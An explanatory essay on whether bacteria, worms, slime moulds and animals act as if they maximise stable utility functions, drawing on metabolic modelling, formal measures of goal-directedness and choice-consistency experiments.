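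A utility function for swimming should therefore assign numbers to concentrations of attractants rather than to food. Even this function may not be stable. Kalinin, Neumann and colleagues (2010) put *E. coli* between serine and α-methylaspartate. The direction the cells swam depended on which of two receptor types they had more of, and the ratio changes as a culture becomes denser. An observer who fitted a function to cells from a young culture would have to refit it for an older one or include the culture's density as a variable.

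Alternatively, the numbers could be assigned to swimming strategies instead of places in the dish. Colin and colleagues describe work by Celani and Vergassola, who found that the response of *E. coli* maximises the *minimum* amount of food the cell obtains across all the concentration patterns it might meet. This can favour a different strategy from maximising expected food. Suppose one strategy yields 10 units in steep gradients and 1 in shallow ones, while another yields 5 and 4. If both kinds of gradient are equally common, the first strategy has the higher average, 5.5 against 4.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 4 against 1. A cell could have inherited the second strategy through selection among its ancestors, without having to compare the two itself.

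### Flux balance analysis

Biologists explicitly assume an objective when they predict a cell's metabolism with *flux balance analysis*. A flux is the rate at which a reaction runs. Suppose a very simple cell has five reactions:

- v₁ takes in sugar, up to 10 molecules a second.
- v₂ turns one sugar molecule into one building block.
- v₃ burns one sugar molecule and releases 4 units of energy.
- v₄ makes new cell material from one building block and 6 units of energy.
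- v₅ spends energy on anything else.

The method assumes that nothing piles up or runs out inside the cell, so each substance must be produced as fast as it is consumed:

sugar: v₁ − v₂ − v₃ = 0
building blocks: v₂ − v₄ = 0
energy: 4v₃ − 6v₄ − v₅ = 0

Biologists combine such equations as S·v = 0, where v is the list of fluxes and S is the table of coefficients. They then set lower and upper limits on each flux. Many combinations of fluxes usually remain possible, so they choose a linear objective (a weighted sum of the fluxes) and compute the combination that maximises it.

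If the objective is growth, v₄, this cell does best by burning 6 sugar molecules a second and building with the other 4, for a growth rate of 4. If a shortage of oxygen limits burning to 3 molecules a second, growth falls to 2, and the cell takes in only 5 molecules although 10 are available. If the objective is instead to release as much energy as possible for other uses, the cell burns all 10 molecules and does not grow at all. The equations allow each of these outcomes, so the prediction depends on the objective.

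### Does *E. coli* maximise growth?

A model that assumes *E. coli* maximises its growth had made correct predictions for many foods, but on glycerol the cells grew more slowly than the predicted optimum. Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002), in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution to achieve in silico predicted optimal growth*, asked whether the cells had not had enough time to adapt. They grew cultures on glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations, under conditions that favoured fast growth. The growth rate repeatedly rose to the predicted optimum.

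This result supports the assumed objective, because the researchers had fixed it before the cells evolved. However, the calculation did not predict how fast the cells took in glycerol and oxygen. It used measured rates, and these also evolved. The experiment also counts against the idea that each cell works out how to grow fastest. The original cells had the same food and nearly the same genes as the evolved cells, but they did not use the best combination of fluxes. Cells that did emerged only after hundreds of generations of selection for growth.

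Growth rate is only one possible objective. *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli* (Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer, 2007) tested 11 objectives against fluxes measured under six conditions. Researchers measure fluxes by feeding cells a heavier form of carbon and seeing where it ends up. No single objective fitted all six conditions. When the cells had plenty of glucose and could respire, maximising the energy obtained per unit of total flux predicted the fluxes best. When food was scarce, maximising the total energy or cell material obtained from the food predicted them better.

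None of the 11 objectives met the standard of one function that needs no refitting, but the cells may have been balancing several of them. *Multidimensional optimality of microbial metabolism* (Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues, 2012) compared flux measurements from nine species of bacteria on three objectives: a high energy yield, a high yield of cell material and a low total flux, which limits the enzymes the cell needs to run its reactions. The measured states lay close to the *Pareto surface*, the set of states in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Schuetz and colleagues proposed that the cells stay slightly off the surface because this makes adjusting easier when conditions change.

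Being close to a Pareto surface is a weaker condition than maximising a stable utility function. A shopper who never pays more than necessary for the same goods may still change her mind daily about which goods she wants. Similarly, a cell can stay near the surface while the weights on its three objectives change with its surroundings. Predicting where on the surface it will be requires a rule for how the weights change.

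Other researchers try to infer the objective from measured fluxes. *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell* (Zhao, Stettner and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that finds every linear objective that fits the data, and applied it to *E. coli* strains from a long evolution experiment. Usually more than one objective fits. In the five-reaction cell, v₂ always equals v₄, so maximising the production of building blocks gives the same fluxes as maximising growth. To find out which objective predicts better, an experimenter would have to make v₂ and v₄ differ, for instance by giving the cell another use for building blocks.

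More recently, in *Inferring metabolic objectives and trade-offs in single cells during embryogenesis*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inferred objectives for mammalian cells from data on their genes and molecules. This is harder than for bacteria because many mammalian cells have functions other than growth. They found a trade-off in early embryos between making glutathione, which protects cells from damage, and making the ingredients for new cell material. They checked the method partly by testing whether it could identify genes that cells need to survive. That supports its predictions, but a weighted objective that predicts a cell's metabolism at one stage may not hold at the next.

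### The boiling-water objection

AI researchers also ask whether *E. coli* has a utility function. The alignment researcher John Wentworth treats this, and whether the bacterium has a model of the world, as basic questions for any theory of agency. If researchers can't answer such questions for a single cell, they may not know what they are asking about an advanced AI. One critic replied that a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient might be no different in kind from the vapour bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which we could describe as "maximising their volume".

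The description of bubbles as maximising their volume is not quite right. In water slightly hotter than its boiling point, surface tension makes a very small bubble shrink and disappear, while a bubble above a critical size grows. A bubble that maximised its volume would grow past the critical size even if it started below it. But this doesn't answer the critic, because *E. coli* can also end up at a small nearby source of sugar and miss a larger one further away.

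A better reply is that researchers can separate the signal a bacterium responds to from what that signal normally indicates. For example, α-methylaspartate attracts the cell without feeding it. If researchers delete the gene for CheY, the cell still swims but no longer tumbles or steers. In the bubble, heat and pressure act directly on the vapour, and one couldn't remove any part to stop the bubble from responding to them while leaving the rest working. The critic could accept all this and point out that a thermostat also has a removable sensor. The bacterium does differ from the bubble in having a control system, but this doesn't show that it has preferences among outcomes.

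Biologists are having a similar argument about whether organisms have agency. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* reports that James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program" in 2025. They argue that the concept either renames something biologists already study or suggests a mysterious force. Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticised, replies that she means organisms' physical capacity to regulate themselves in response to their conditions, without conscious desire, and that biologists can test whether it exists. One can also settle the question by definition. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts bacteria and all other living organisms as agents, but its definition is deliberately weak and leaves open what their goals are.

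### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour. He distinguished the *physical stance*, in which we predict a system's behaviour from its parts and the laws of physics, from the *intentional stance*, in which we treat the system as a rational agent and predict what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

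*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system by its goal with describing it by its mechanism. Newton's laws are the simpler way to predict a falling stone's path, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground still leaves its parabola unexplained. For a program that plays the board game Go, the goal is the simpler description. "It wants to win" predicts a great deal about the program's moves, while a description of its mechanism would have to include a huge list of numbers, even for a network that responds to each position without searching ahead. For a thermostat, "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

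*E. coli* seems closest to the thermostat. The mechanistic description, "it tumbles less when the attractant has been rising", is about as short as the goal description, "it is trying to reach more attractant". The goal description is useful for predicting where a crowd of cells will gather. But the circuit also lets us predict that a cell will return to its usual tumbling after the attractant stops rising, and that α-methylaspartate will attract it.

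### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis directly specifies how a system responds to its inputs. An *agent* hypothesis specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds of hypothesis start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

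They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent hypotheses than under the device hypotheses. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, its path was much more probable under the device hypotheses, although an onlooker might have thought that the triangle turning at walls "wants to avoid walls".

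In the case most relevant to stable objectives, a triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent if the agent hypotheses allowed occasional changes of goal, but the device hypotheses fitted better if an agent had to have one fixed goal. A system can therefore pass this test without having a stable objective. The result also depends on which goals and devices the observer includes, and Orseau and colleagues accept that it is subjective in this sense.

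### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

The comparison uses only what a system actually does, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this can make luck look like purpose. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will go left if the experimenter starts putting the cheese there and the mouse has a chance to learn this.

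Kenton and colleagues do not count an ordinary thermostat as an agent on its own, because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which do not adapt to such changes once training has ended.

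A single *E. coli* cell appears to fail in the same way. It swims up a gradient of α-methylaspartate even though this doesn't lead it to food. In a well-stirred flask, swimming doesn't help the cell reach more food because the concentration is the same everywhere. According to Colin and colleagues, building and running the flagella can take up to several percent of the cell's protein and energy, and cells that make them in such conditions can grow significantly more slowly.

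Bacteria do adapt over many generations, as Kargeti and colleagues showed. They deleted single genes of the chemotaxis circuit, then grew the bacteria in soft agar for 30 rounds, selecting for cells that spread well. At first, none of the strains could spread. Strains without CheR, one of the enzymes that reset the receptors, evolved to spread about half as far as normal cells. Mutations in their receptors, and often in CheB, helped them drift towards attractants without the short-term memory that biologists had thought necessary. Strains without CheA, CheY or any receptors did not recover.

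Nagel proposed that reaching the same result by a different route is one of the behavioural marks of goal-directedness. But here a population found the new route through mutation and selection, and the experimenters had decided what to select for. They had also altered the cells rather than the effects of swimming, so the experiment was not exactly Kenton and colleagues' test. It still supports their point that simple systems get much of their apparent purpose from the process that made them. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* draws the more sceptical conclusion that if selection has shaped an organism's goal-directed behaviour, the organism doesn't cause that behaviour any more than a robot lawnmower causes its own.

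### Measuring goal-directedness in a toy bacterium

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the score is:

score = highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P_β(action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible actions)]

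P_β is the prediction of a model that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), so it takes better actions more often. When β is 0, the model acts at random, and as β grows, it approaches perfect maximisation. Choosing the β that predicts best allows for systems that pursue a goal imperfectly. With two possible actions, the score ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.693.

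Suppose we release many toy bacteria in a narrow tube, half heading towards sugar and half away from it. In the next second, each cell either keeps swimming in the same direction or tumbles on the spot. Cells heading towards the sugar have a 90 percent chance of swimming on, and cells heading away have a 70 percent chance. We propose a utility of 1 for moving a step closer to the sugar, −1 for moving a step away and 0 for tumbling.

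The better action is to run when heading towards the sugar and to tumble when heading away. Its advantage is one unit in both cases, so the model must predict that cells take it equally often in both. The cells actually take it 90 percent of the time when heading towards the sugar and 30 percent when heading away, an average of 60 percent. The model's best prediction is therefore 60 percent, which gives a score of 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 + ln 2, or about 0.020. Other descriptions of the same cells score much higher.

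| Description of the cells | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|
| They seek sugar, with the best β | 0.020 |
| They run 80 percent of the time, whatever their direction | 0.193 |
| They run 90 percent of the time towards sugar and 70 percent away | 0.225 |
| Perfect prediction | 0.693 |

Most of what we can predict about these cells comes from their general tendency to run, wherever the sugar is. But the small difference between 90 and 70 percent is enough to make them drift towards the sugar. Behaviour can therefore have a low score and still reliably reach the goal.

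We could raise the score by adding a bonus for running to the utility function. If running in either direction is worth an extra 2.26 units, the model predicts both percentages exactly and scores 0.225. But we have adjusted two numbers, β and the bonus, to match two percentages, so we have only restated the last description of the cells in terms of utility. MacDermott and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, where utility may depend freely on a system's own actions, every system that acts without randomness gets the highest possible score.

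The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the cells. After the cells have swum freely for a while, about three quarters of them are heading towards the sugar, because runs in that direction last three times as long. If we score each step separately as before, the cells take the better action 75 percent of the time and the score rises to about 0.13, although they follow the same rule. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that combining their measure with the changes to the environment that Kenton and colleagues use might help to separate true goals from ones that fit only in familiar conditions.

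Finally, a cell that consistently swam away from sugar could score as highly as one that swam towards it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. The measure shows how strongly behaviour depends on a utility function, and the sign of β shows whether the system is maximising or minimising it.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has made a much broader claim, that all organisms act so as to minimise a single quantity, called *variational free energy*. It measures how badly an organism's internal model accounts for what it senses:

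F = −ln p(o) + D

Here p(o) is the probability of the organism's current sensations o under its model, so the surprise, −ln p(o), is high when the sensations are improbable. D measures how far the organism's beliefs about the outside world are from the best inference it could draw from those sensations. D is never negative, so free energy is at least as high as the surprise. An organism can lower free energy by improving its beliefs or by acting to bring about sensations that its model makes likely.

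Suppose a bacterium's model gives a probability of 0.9 to sensing plenty of attractant and 0.1 to sensing little. The surprise is about 0.11 in the first case and 2.30 in the second, so a cell that minimised surprise would look for attractant. The model's "expectations" therefore act as preferences. We can turn any utility function over a finite list of sensations into such a model by making each sensation's probability proportional to e^utility. Minimising surprise under that model is then the same as maximising the utility. We therefore can't predict what an organism will do from the claim that it minimises surprise until someone specifies the model independently of the behaviour.

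The principle's defenders also claim to derive it from physics. They start from a *Markov blanket*, a set of states (such as those of a cell's membrane) that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. They argue that if the system persists, we can describe its internal states as if they were inferring what is outside and minimising free energy.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) showed that important steps in this argument do not hold in general. Different papers had used non-equivalent definitions of a Markov blanket, and the derivation relied on unstated assumptions. They gave counterexamples to the original mathematical result and concluded that interpreting internal states as making inferences was not sufficiently justified. They did not claim that the general idea was beyond repair. Friston, Da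 Costa and Parr replied that the criticism concerned an early formulation, and used their reply to discuss what the later theory assumes about how a system's states influence one another.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined how often those assumptions hold. Even in very simple linear systems, two of the main requirements held only for a narrow range of parameters. Meeting them required a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living organism.

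## Do animals and slime moulds choose consistently?

An experimenter can test whether an animal chooses consistently by offering it two foods, then changing the options and checking whether one ranking explains both choices. Results differ between species, and sometimes within one. In one laboratory, the nematode worm *C. elegans* chose between foods as if it were maximising a utility function. In another, it preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, which no single ranking can explain.

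### A worm on a budget

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long that eats bacteria. Katzen and colleagues clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid. One stream carried better bacteria, on which worms grow quickly, and the other carried poorer bacteria, on which they grow more slowly. The worm could still swing its head between the streams. It swallows by contracting its throat, and electrodes recorded every contraction.

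In this set-up, contractions serve as money, because a worm that uses one in the first stream cannot also use it in the second. A food's price is the number of contractions needed to swallow a given amount, so halving the density of bacteria in a stream doubles the price. Katzen and colleagues varied the densities of the two streams to create seven different budgets. Some worms fed much more than others, so the researchers recorded the share of its contractions that each worm used on each food. If the better food has density 1 and the poorer food density 3, for example, a worm that uses 60 percent of its contractions on the better food gets 0.6 units of it and 1.2 units of the other.

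When the foods were equally dense, most of the worms' contractions went to the better one, but when the better one was dilute enough, most went to the poorer one. Their average choices on the seven budgets did not violate GARP, whether or not the worms had already eaten both foods. To check whether they had missed a violation by chance, the researchers simulated 100 million data sets with the same averages and margins of error, and none contained one. A utility function that economists often use for human consumers also fitted the averages well.

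However, each worm faced only one budget, for 12 minutes, because a longer meal might have changed what it wanted. It takes at least two choices to show inconsistency, so no individual worm could have failed the test. Averages can also be consistent when individuals are not. Suppose many shoppers have $8 each to spend every day, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to spend it all on apples or all on oranges. On Monday, when apples cost $1 and oranges $2, each shopper buys 8 apples or 4 oranges, so the average is 4 apples and 2 oranges. On Tuesday, when the prices are reversed, the average is 2 apples and 4 oranges. These averages satisfy GARP. Yet about a quarter of the shoppers bought only oranges when oranges were expensive and only apples when apples were expensive, which is as inconsistent as anyone can be on these budgets.

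The worms did not choose at random, since price and quality both affected their choices, but the test was easy to pass. A chooser that divided its contractions at random would have passed with a probability of 0.87. Katzen and colleagues therefore turned to eleven budgets from experiments on people, which a random chooser passes with a probability of only 0.06. They fitted a curve to the results from the seven budgets and used it to predict what worms would choose on the eleven, without offering those budgets to worms. The predictions contained no violations, and when the researchers added random variation, the predictions still passed at least 98 percent of the time. This result is only as reliable as the assumption that the curve also describes choices on the eleven budgets.

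One reviewer of Katzen and colleagues doubted that the worms were trading off two goods. The better bacteria might give off more of some attractive smell, and a worm that always favoured the stronger smell would produce the same results. Worms raised on either food fed more slowly when they met the other, as they do with bacteria they have not eaten before, which is some evidence that they can tell the two apart. The reviewer also noted that a worm following one smell would still choose consistently, so the objection is more about what the worm values than whether its choices are consistent.

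The same reviewer pointed out that the worms had no fixed budget, since they could feed as much or as little as they liked. Using shares of contractions provides budgets for the calculation, but the worms did not have to stay within them.

### Three smells in a circle

In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) tested smells and tastes instead of food. They placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with one attractive chemical on two opposite sides and another on the remaining two. A drug at each spot immobilised the worms that reached it, so the researchers could count how many had gone to each chemical. They compared 28 options, made from seven chemicals at various strengths, in all 378 possible pairs.

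Most of these choices fitted a single ranking. More than 85 percent of the time, worms preferred whichever option attracted them more strongly on its own. But they also reliably ranked three smells in a circle, preferring trimethylthiazole (TT) to isoamyl alcohol (IA), IA to diacetyl (DA), and DA to TT.

A group's choices can form a circle even if every member chooses consistently. Suppose a third of the worms rank the smells TT, IA, DA, another third rank them IA, DA, TT, and the rest rank them DA, TT, IA. Then two thirds of the worms prefer TT to IA, two thirds prefer IA to DA, and two thirds prefer DA to TT. To rule this out, Iwanir and colleagues gave the few worms that had chosen TT over DA the same choice again. Worms with a fixed preference for TT should have chosen it again, but most chose DA.

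Of the 243 sets of three chemicals that the researchers could classify with statistical confidence, only 3 percent formed a full circle. The researchers warn that such percentages depend heavily on which chemicals they tested.

To find the cause, the researchers spread one chemical evenly through the dish and measured how strongly another attracted the worms. With enough DA in the background, worms that would normally approach TT avoided it. Background TT had no such effect on their attraction to DA. Recordings of nerve activity pointed to a pair of sensory neurons called AWA, which respond to both smells and drive the worm towards them. Other neurons produce a weak aversion to TT, which the AWA neurons usually outweigh. When DA is present, the AWA neurons respond less to TT, so the worm avoids it. To check this explanation, the researchers tested mutants without the receptor that AWA neurons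 use to detect DA, and these worms still approached TT when DA was in the background.

TT therefore has no fixed value for a worm. It is attractive enough to beat IA, but the presence of DA makes it less attractive. This kind of interference can also change the ranking of two other options. With only IA and DA in the dish, worms preferred IA by about two to one. When TT was added, only about 10 percent of the worms chose it, but the others preferred DA to IA by about two to one. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, at least if an option that so few worms choose counts as irrelevant.

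The two worm experiments are compatible. A test with two foods cannot reveal circular preferences among three options, and Iwanir and colleagues used pure chemicals at concentrations that worms may not usually encounter in nature. A single ranking predicts most of a worm's choices between smells. It fails for particular combinations, and researchers can trace how those combinations affect the worm's neurons.

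### A slime mould with a third option

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single cell with many nuclei that can spread into a visible mat. It has no neurons, but it creeps towards food and avoids light, which harms it. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) used it to ask whether inconsistent choices come from how brains process information or are a more general feature of living things.

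Latty and Beekman offered slime moulds patches of food that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit. The moulds' pairwise choices were transitive. National Geographic's *brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes one pair, 3 percent oatmeal in the dark and 5 percent oatmeal in the light, between which the moulds had no preference. But preferences between two foods could shift when Latty and Beekman added a third, worse one. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved moulds then chose one of the original two much more often than before, although they didn't like the new food.

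The strength of this evidence depends on how the choices changed. A strict requirement is that the ratio of choices between two options should stay the same when a third is added, but a group can violate this even if every member has a fixed ranking. Suppose half of a group of moulds prefer food X and half prefer food Y. If a new food attracts half of those that preferred Y, the ratio of X to Y choices goes from 1:1 to 2:1, although no mould has changed how it ranks X and Y. Violations of *regularity*, the weaker requirement that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular, are stronger evidence of inconsistency. If X's share rises from 50 to 70 percent when a food is added, some moulds must have switched to X because of a food they did not choose, which no mixture of fixed rankings can explain. The worms that turned to DA violated regularity too, since DA's share rose from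 about a third to more than half.

*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* proposes a cause that doesn't require the mould to compare foods. Many biological systems without a central controller reach decisions by *positive feedback*, in which an option that already has more support attracts still more. Suppose a mould's growth on each patch is proportional to the patch's quality times the square of the share of the mould already there. Patch X has quality 1.2 and patch Y has quality 1. If chance has put 44 percent of the mould on X and 56 percent on Y, relative growth is 1.2 × 0.44² = 0.23 on X and 1 × 0.56² = 0.31 on Y, so Y pulls further ahead and wins. Now suppose a third patch, with quality 0.8, has drawn off 15 of Y's 56 percentage points. Growth on X is still 0.23, but it falls to 0.17 on Y and is only 0.02 on the third patch, so X wins. The third patch ends up with no mould,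 but its presence has changed the winner from Y to X.

Feedback of this kind usually leads the mould to the better food quickly, without it having to measure every option first. But the strength of feedback that works best depends on the number of options, so a system tuned for two options can behave differently when there are three. Ant colonies also use positive feedback, but in some situations they choose consistently where slime moulds do not.

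Slime moulds choose more consistently when the choice is simpler or when the experimenter measures something closer to what they need. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that they reliably choose the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as temperature, light or food concentration. Researchers have also given them six pairs of foods with unsuitable proportions of protein and carbohydrate. Each time, the moulds spread over the two foods in the proportions that gave them the same overall diet, the one on which they grew best. A utility function that depended on the final mixture of nutrients would have fitted all six results, whereas fixed values for the individual foods would have needed revising for every pair.

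### Starlings, fruit flies and monkeys

Bateson (2002) gave starlings a choice between three sources of food pellets. One always delivered the same number, another varied, and the last varied even more. She tested the birds on each pair and on all three together. Overall, their choices violated neither transitivity nor regularity. But the birds favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when all three sources were available than when only those two were. Bateson suggested that starlings may judge food by comparing it with what else is available. The shift violates the requirement that the ratio of choices between two options stay constant when a third is added. But because it doesn't violate regularity, birds with fixed but varied preferences could also have produced it.

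Tiago Monteiro and colleagues later tested starlings while trying to keep the birds' hunger the same across conditions. In one experiment, they trained the birds with five options that differed only in how long the food took to arrive. In a second, they used six options that differed only in the probability of a reward. The birds then chose repeatedly from sets of two and three options. Their choices met a demanding version of transitivity. If a bird chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time, not just more than half the time. Adding a third option did not change the birds' preferences between the other two.

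Besides the control of hunger, these two experiments differ in the choices they offered. Monteiro and colleagues varied one feature at a time, so the birds never had to weigh a long delay against a better chance of food. Their problem, like that of the slime moulds choosing between two temperatures, was easier than combining several features into one value.

Fruit flies can rank potential mates, which are more complicated than food. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) let males choose between females from several inbred lines. The males' choices put the lines in a single transitive order, and males who followed it had more offspring. The order stayed mostly the same when the researchers impaired the flies' sight or sense of smell, so it did not depend on a single cue. Experiments on choice often test only for consistency, but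 this one also found a reproductive benefit.

Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to trade tokens for food, then changed the price of a food and the number of tokens the monkeys could spend. The capuchins bought more of whatever had become cheaper, in line with GARP. But they were less consistent about gambles. One trader showed them one piece of apple and sometimes added a second, while another showed them two and sometimes took one away. The capuchins preferred the first trader, although both gave the same amount on average. Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz let rhesus monkeys choose between combinations of two drinks. The monkeys' preferences were transitive, and they also satisfied the weak axiom when the number of options changed.

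Capuchins also raise a problem for the assumption that more is better, on which GARP depends. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025) investigates a bias in which an animal does not prefer a favourite food plus a less popular one to the favourite food alone. Individuals differed a great deal. An experimenter who assumed that a monkey with this bias always prefers the larger bundle could mistake a stable preference for a violation of GARP.

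### How a good forager can prefer in a circle

Behavioural ecologists reply that inconsistent choices may serve an animal best. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that a forager that maximises its rate of food intake can violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the food on offer now carries information about what will be available soon. In their model, foods appear and disappear at random, but a simpler example with fixed times shows how circular choices can arise.

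Suppose an animal finds two foods every ten minutes. It eats one, then the other if that one is still there, and finds no more food until the next pair appears.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Time before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 units | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| B | 8 units | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| C | 10 units | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |

When the animal finds A and B, it can eat only one, because the other will be gone by the time it finishes. It should therefore take B, which has more energy. When it finds B and C, it again gets only one, so it should take C, which has more energy than B. When it finds A and C, however, it can eat A in two minutes and then eat C, which is still there, for a total of 16 units of energy. If it started with C, it would lose A and get only 10. The best forager therefore takes B over A, C over B, and A over C.

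Now suppose the animal finds all three. Its best plan is to eat A and then C, so it takes A first, although it would have taken B if only A and B were available. C affects the first choice because the animal will eat it next, but an observer who records only the first choice will conclude that an option the animal didn't take reversed its preference between A and B. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares this to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. She may be right to choose house B when only A and B are for sale, and house A when C is also for sale, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

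The animal in the example does maximise a stable utility function, the total energy it gets from each visit. The mistake was to treat A, B and C as its options when its real options were plans such as "A, then C". BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational* makes a similar point about the published model, in which the forager must consider whether something better might soon appear as well as rank the foods.

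Risk can also make choices circular. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an option can be valuable as insurance against bad luck, even to an animal that isn't currently choosing it. Suppose an animal dies after two days in a row without food, and whichever two of three foods it finds today will also be there tomorrow. The reliable food gives 2 units every day. The fairly reliable one gives 2 units nine days out of ten and otherwise nothing. The risky one gives 6 units half the time and otherwise nothing.

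If the animal ate yesterday, it can choose the risky food over the reliable one, because if it gets nothing today it can eat the reliable food tomorrow. It should choose the reliable food over the fairly reliable one, which is never better and sometimes worse. But if its options are the fairly reliable food and the risky one, it has no safe alternative for tomorrow. Choosing the risky food today and the fairly reliable food tomorrow gives it a 5 percent chance of going hungry on both days, against 1 percent if it chooses the fairly reliable food both times. An animal for which survival matters more than extra food will therefore choose the fairly reliable food over the risky one, so its three choices form a cycle.

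### Hunger and habits from the wild

An animal's own condition can make its choices look inconsistent too. Unlike a person, who can be told what the options are, an animal has to learn them by trying them many times, and it eats as it learns. If the experimenter adds a third option that gives little food, the animal may finish its training hungrier than it would have with two. Hunger may then make it prefer food that comes quickly, so the third option will seem to have directly changed its preference between the original two.

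*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports experiments with starlings that separated the effect of adding a poor option from the effect of hunger. Adding the option affected the birds' choices when it also changed how hungry they were, but not when the experimenters removed this difference in hunger. A utility function that ranked foods alone would therefore have needed refitting when the birds' hunger changed, while one that took account of both food and hunger would not.

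The other common problem is that a laboratory may not resemble the places where an animal's habits evolved. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules of behaviour may work equally well where an animal's ancestors lived but give very different results somewhere new. Selection would not have favoured the rule that also works in a laboratory over the others.

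Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-dependent preferences in starlings*, note that foraging animals typically meet one opportunity at a time and either pursue it or skip it. They only occasionally face several at once, as they do in laboratory choice tests. Animals that meet food one item at a time benefit from remembering how good an item was for its surroundings. A bird should skip a mediocre insect in a rich wood, where it will soon find a better one, but eat the same insect in a poor wood.

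The same memory can mislead a bird choosing between two items side by side. ENEWSPF (2011) reports Oxford research in which starlings pecking coloured keys for food paid too much attention to context. It likens them to shoppers who know one product as the best in a budget supermarket and another as part of the range in a more expensive one. Cues linking an option to its original setting made the birds' choices worse when two options appeared together, but better when options appeared one at a time and the birds could reject them. The researchers suggested that animals keep using context because in nature they meet options one at a time far more often.

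### Which explanations could have failed?

The problem with this reply is that an observer can make any behaviour consistent by adding hunger, expectations, surroundings and evolutionary history to the description of a choice. For instance, someone could say that the worms avoid TT near DA because the two smells together were once a sign of danger in the wild. That would explain the circle, but so would many other stories. An explanation that appeals to an animal's condition or expectations is informative only if it predicts a choice that the animal might not have made.

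The experiment on hunger in starlings meets this standard. If hunger changed the birds' preferences, the effect of the poor option had to disappear when hunger no longer differed, but it could have persisted. The work on context also tested a prediction that could have been wrong, since the birds might have done worse with context cues even when they met options one at a time.

*Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) describes another good test, in which starlings chose between two options with different probabilities of food after a delay. With one option, a signal showed in advance whether food was coming. The birds seemed to be giving up food, because they preferred this option even though it gave food less often and they could not use the information.

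In the wild, however, such information can save time. Suppose a predator needs 1 minute to find prey and 10 minutes to chase it. It catches one kind of prey in 20 percent of chases, but can tell at the start of each chase whether it will succeed. It catches another kind in half of chases, but finds out only at the end. If it gives up hopeless chases at once, each catch of the first kind takes an average of five searches and one chase, or 15 minutes. Each catch of the second kind takes an average of two searches and two chases, or 22 minutes, so the prey that escapes more often is the better choice. If the predator had to finish every chase, each catch of the first kind would take 55 minutes. The starlings in the laboratory were in roughly this position.

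If the birds' preference comes from a rule that suits such chases, it should depend on when the information arrives, because information that comes at the last moment saves no time. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this and found that starlings strongly preferred the less generous option when they got the information just after choosing, but not when they got it just before the outcome. A general liking for information would not obviously predict this difference. The result supports the idea that the rule evolved for situations in which animals can act on early information, although it cannot show which situations those were.

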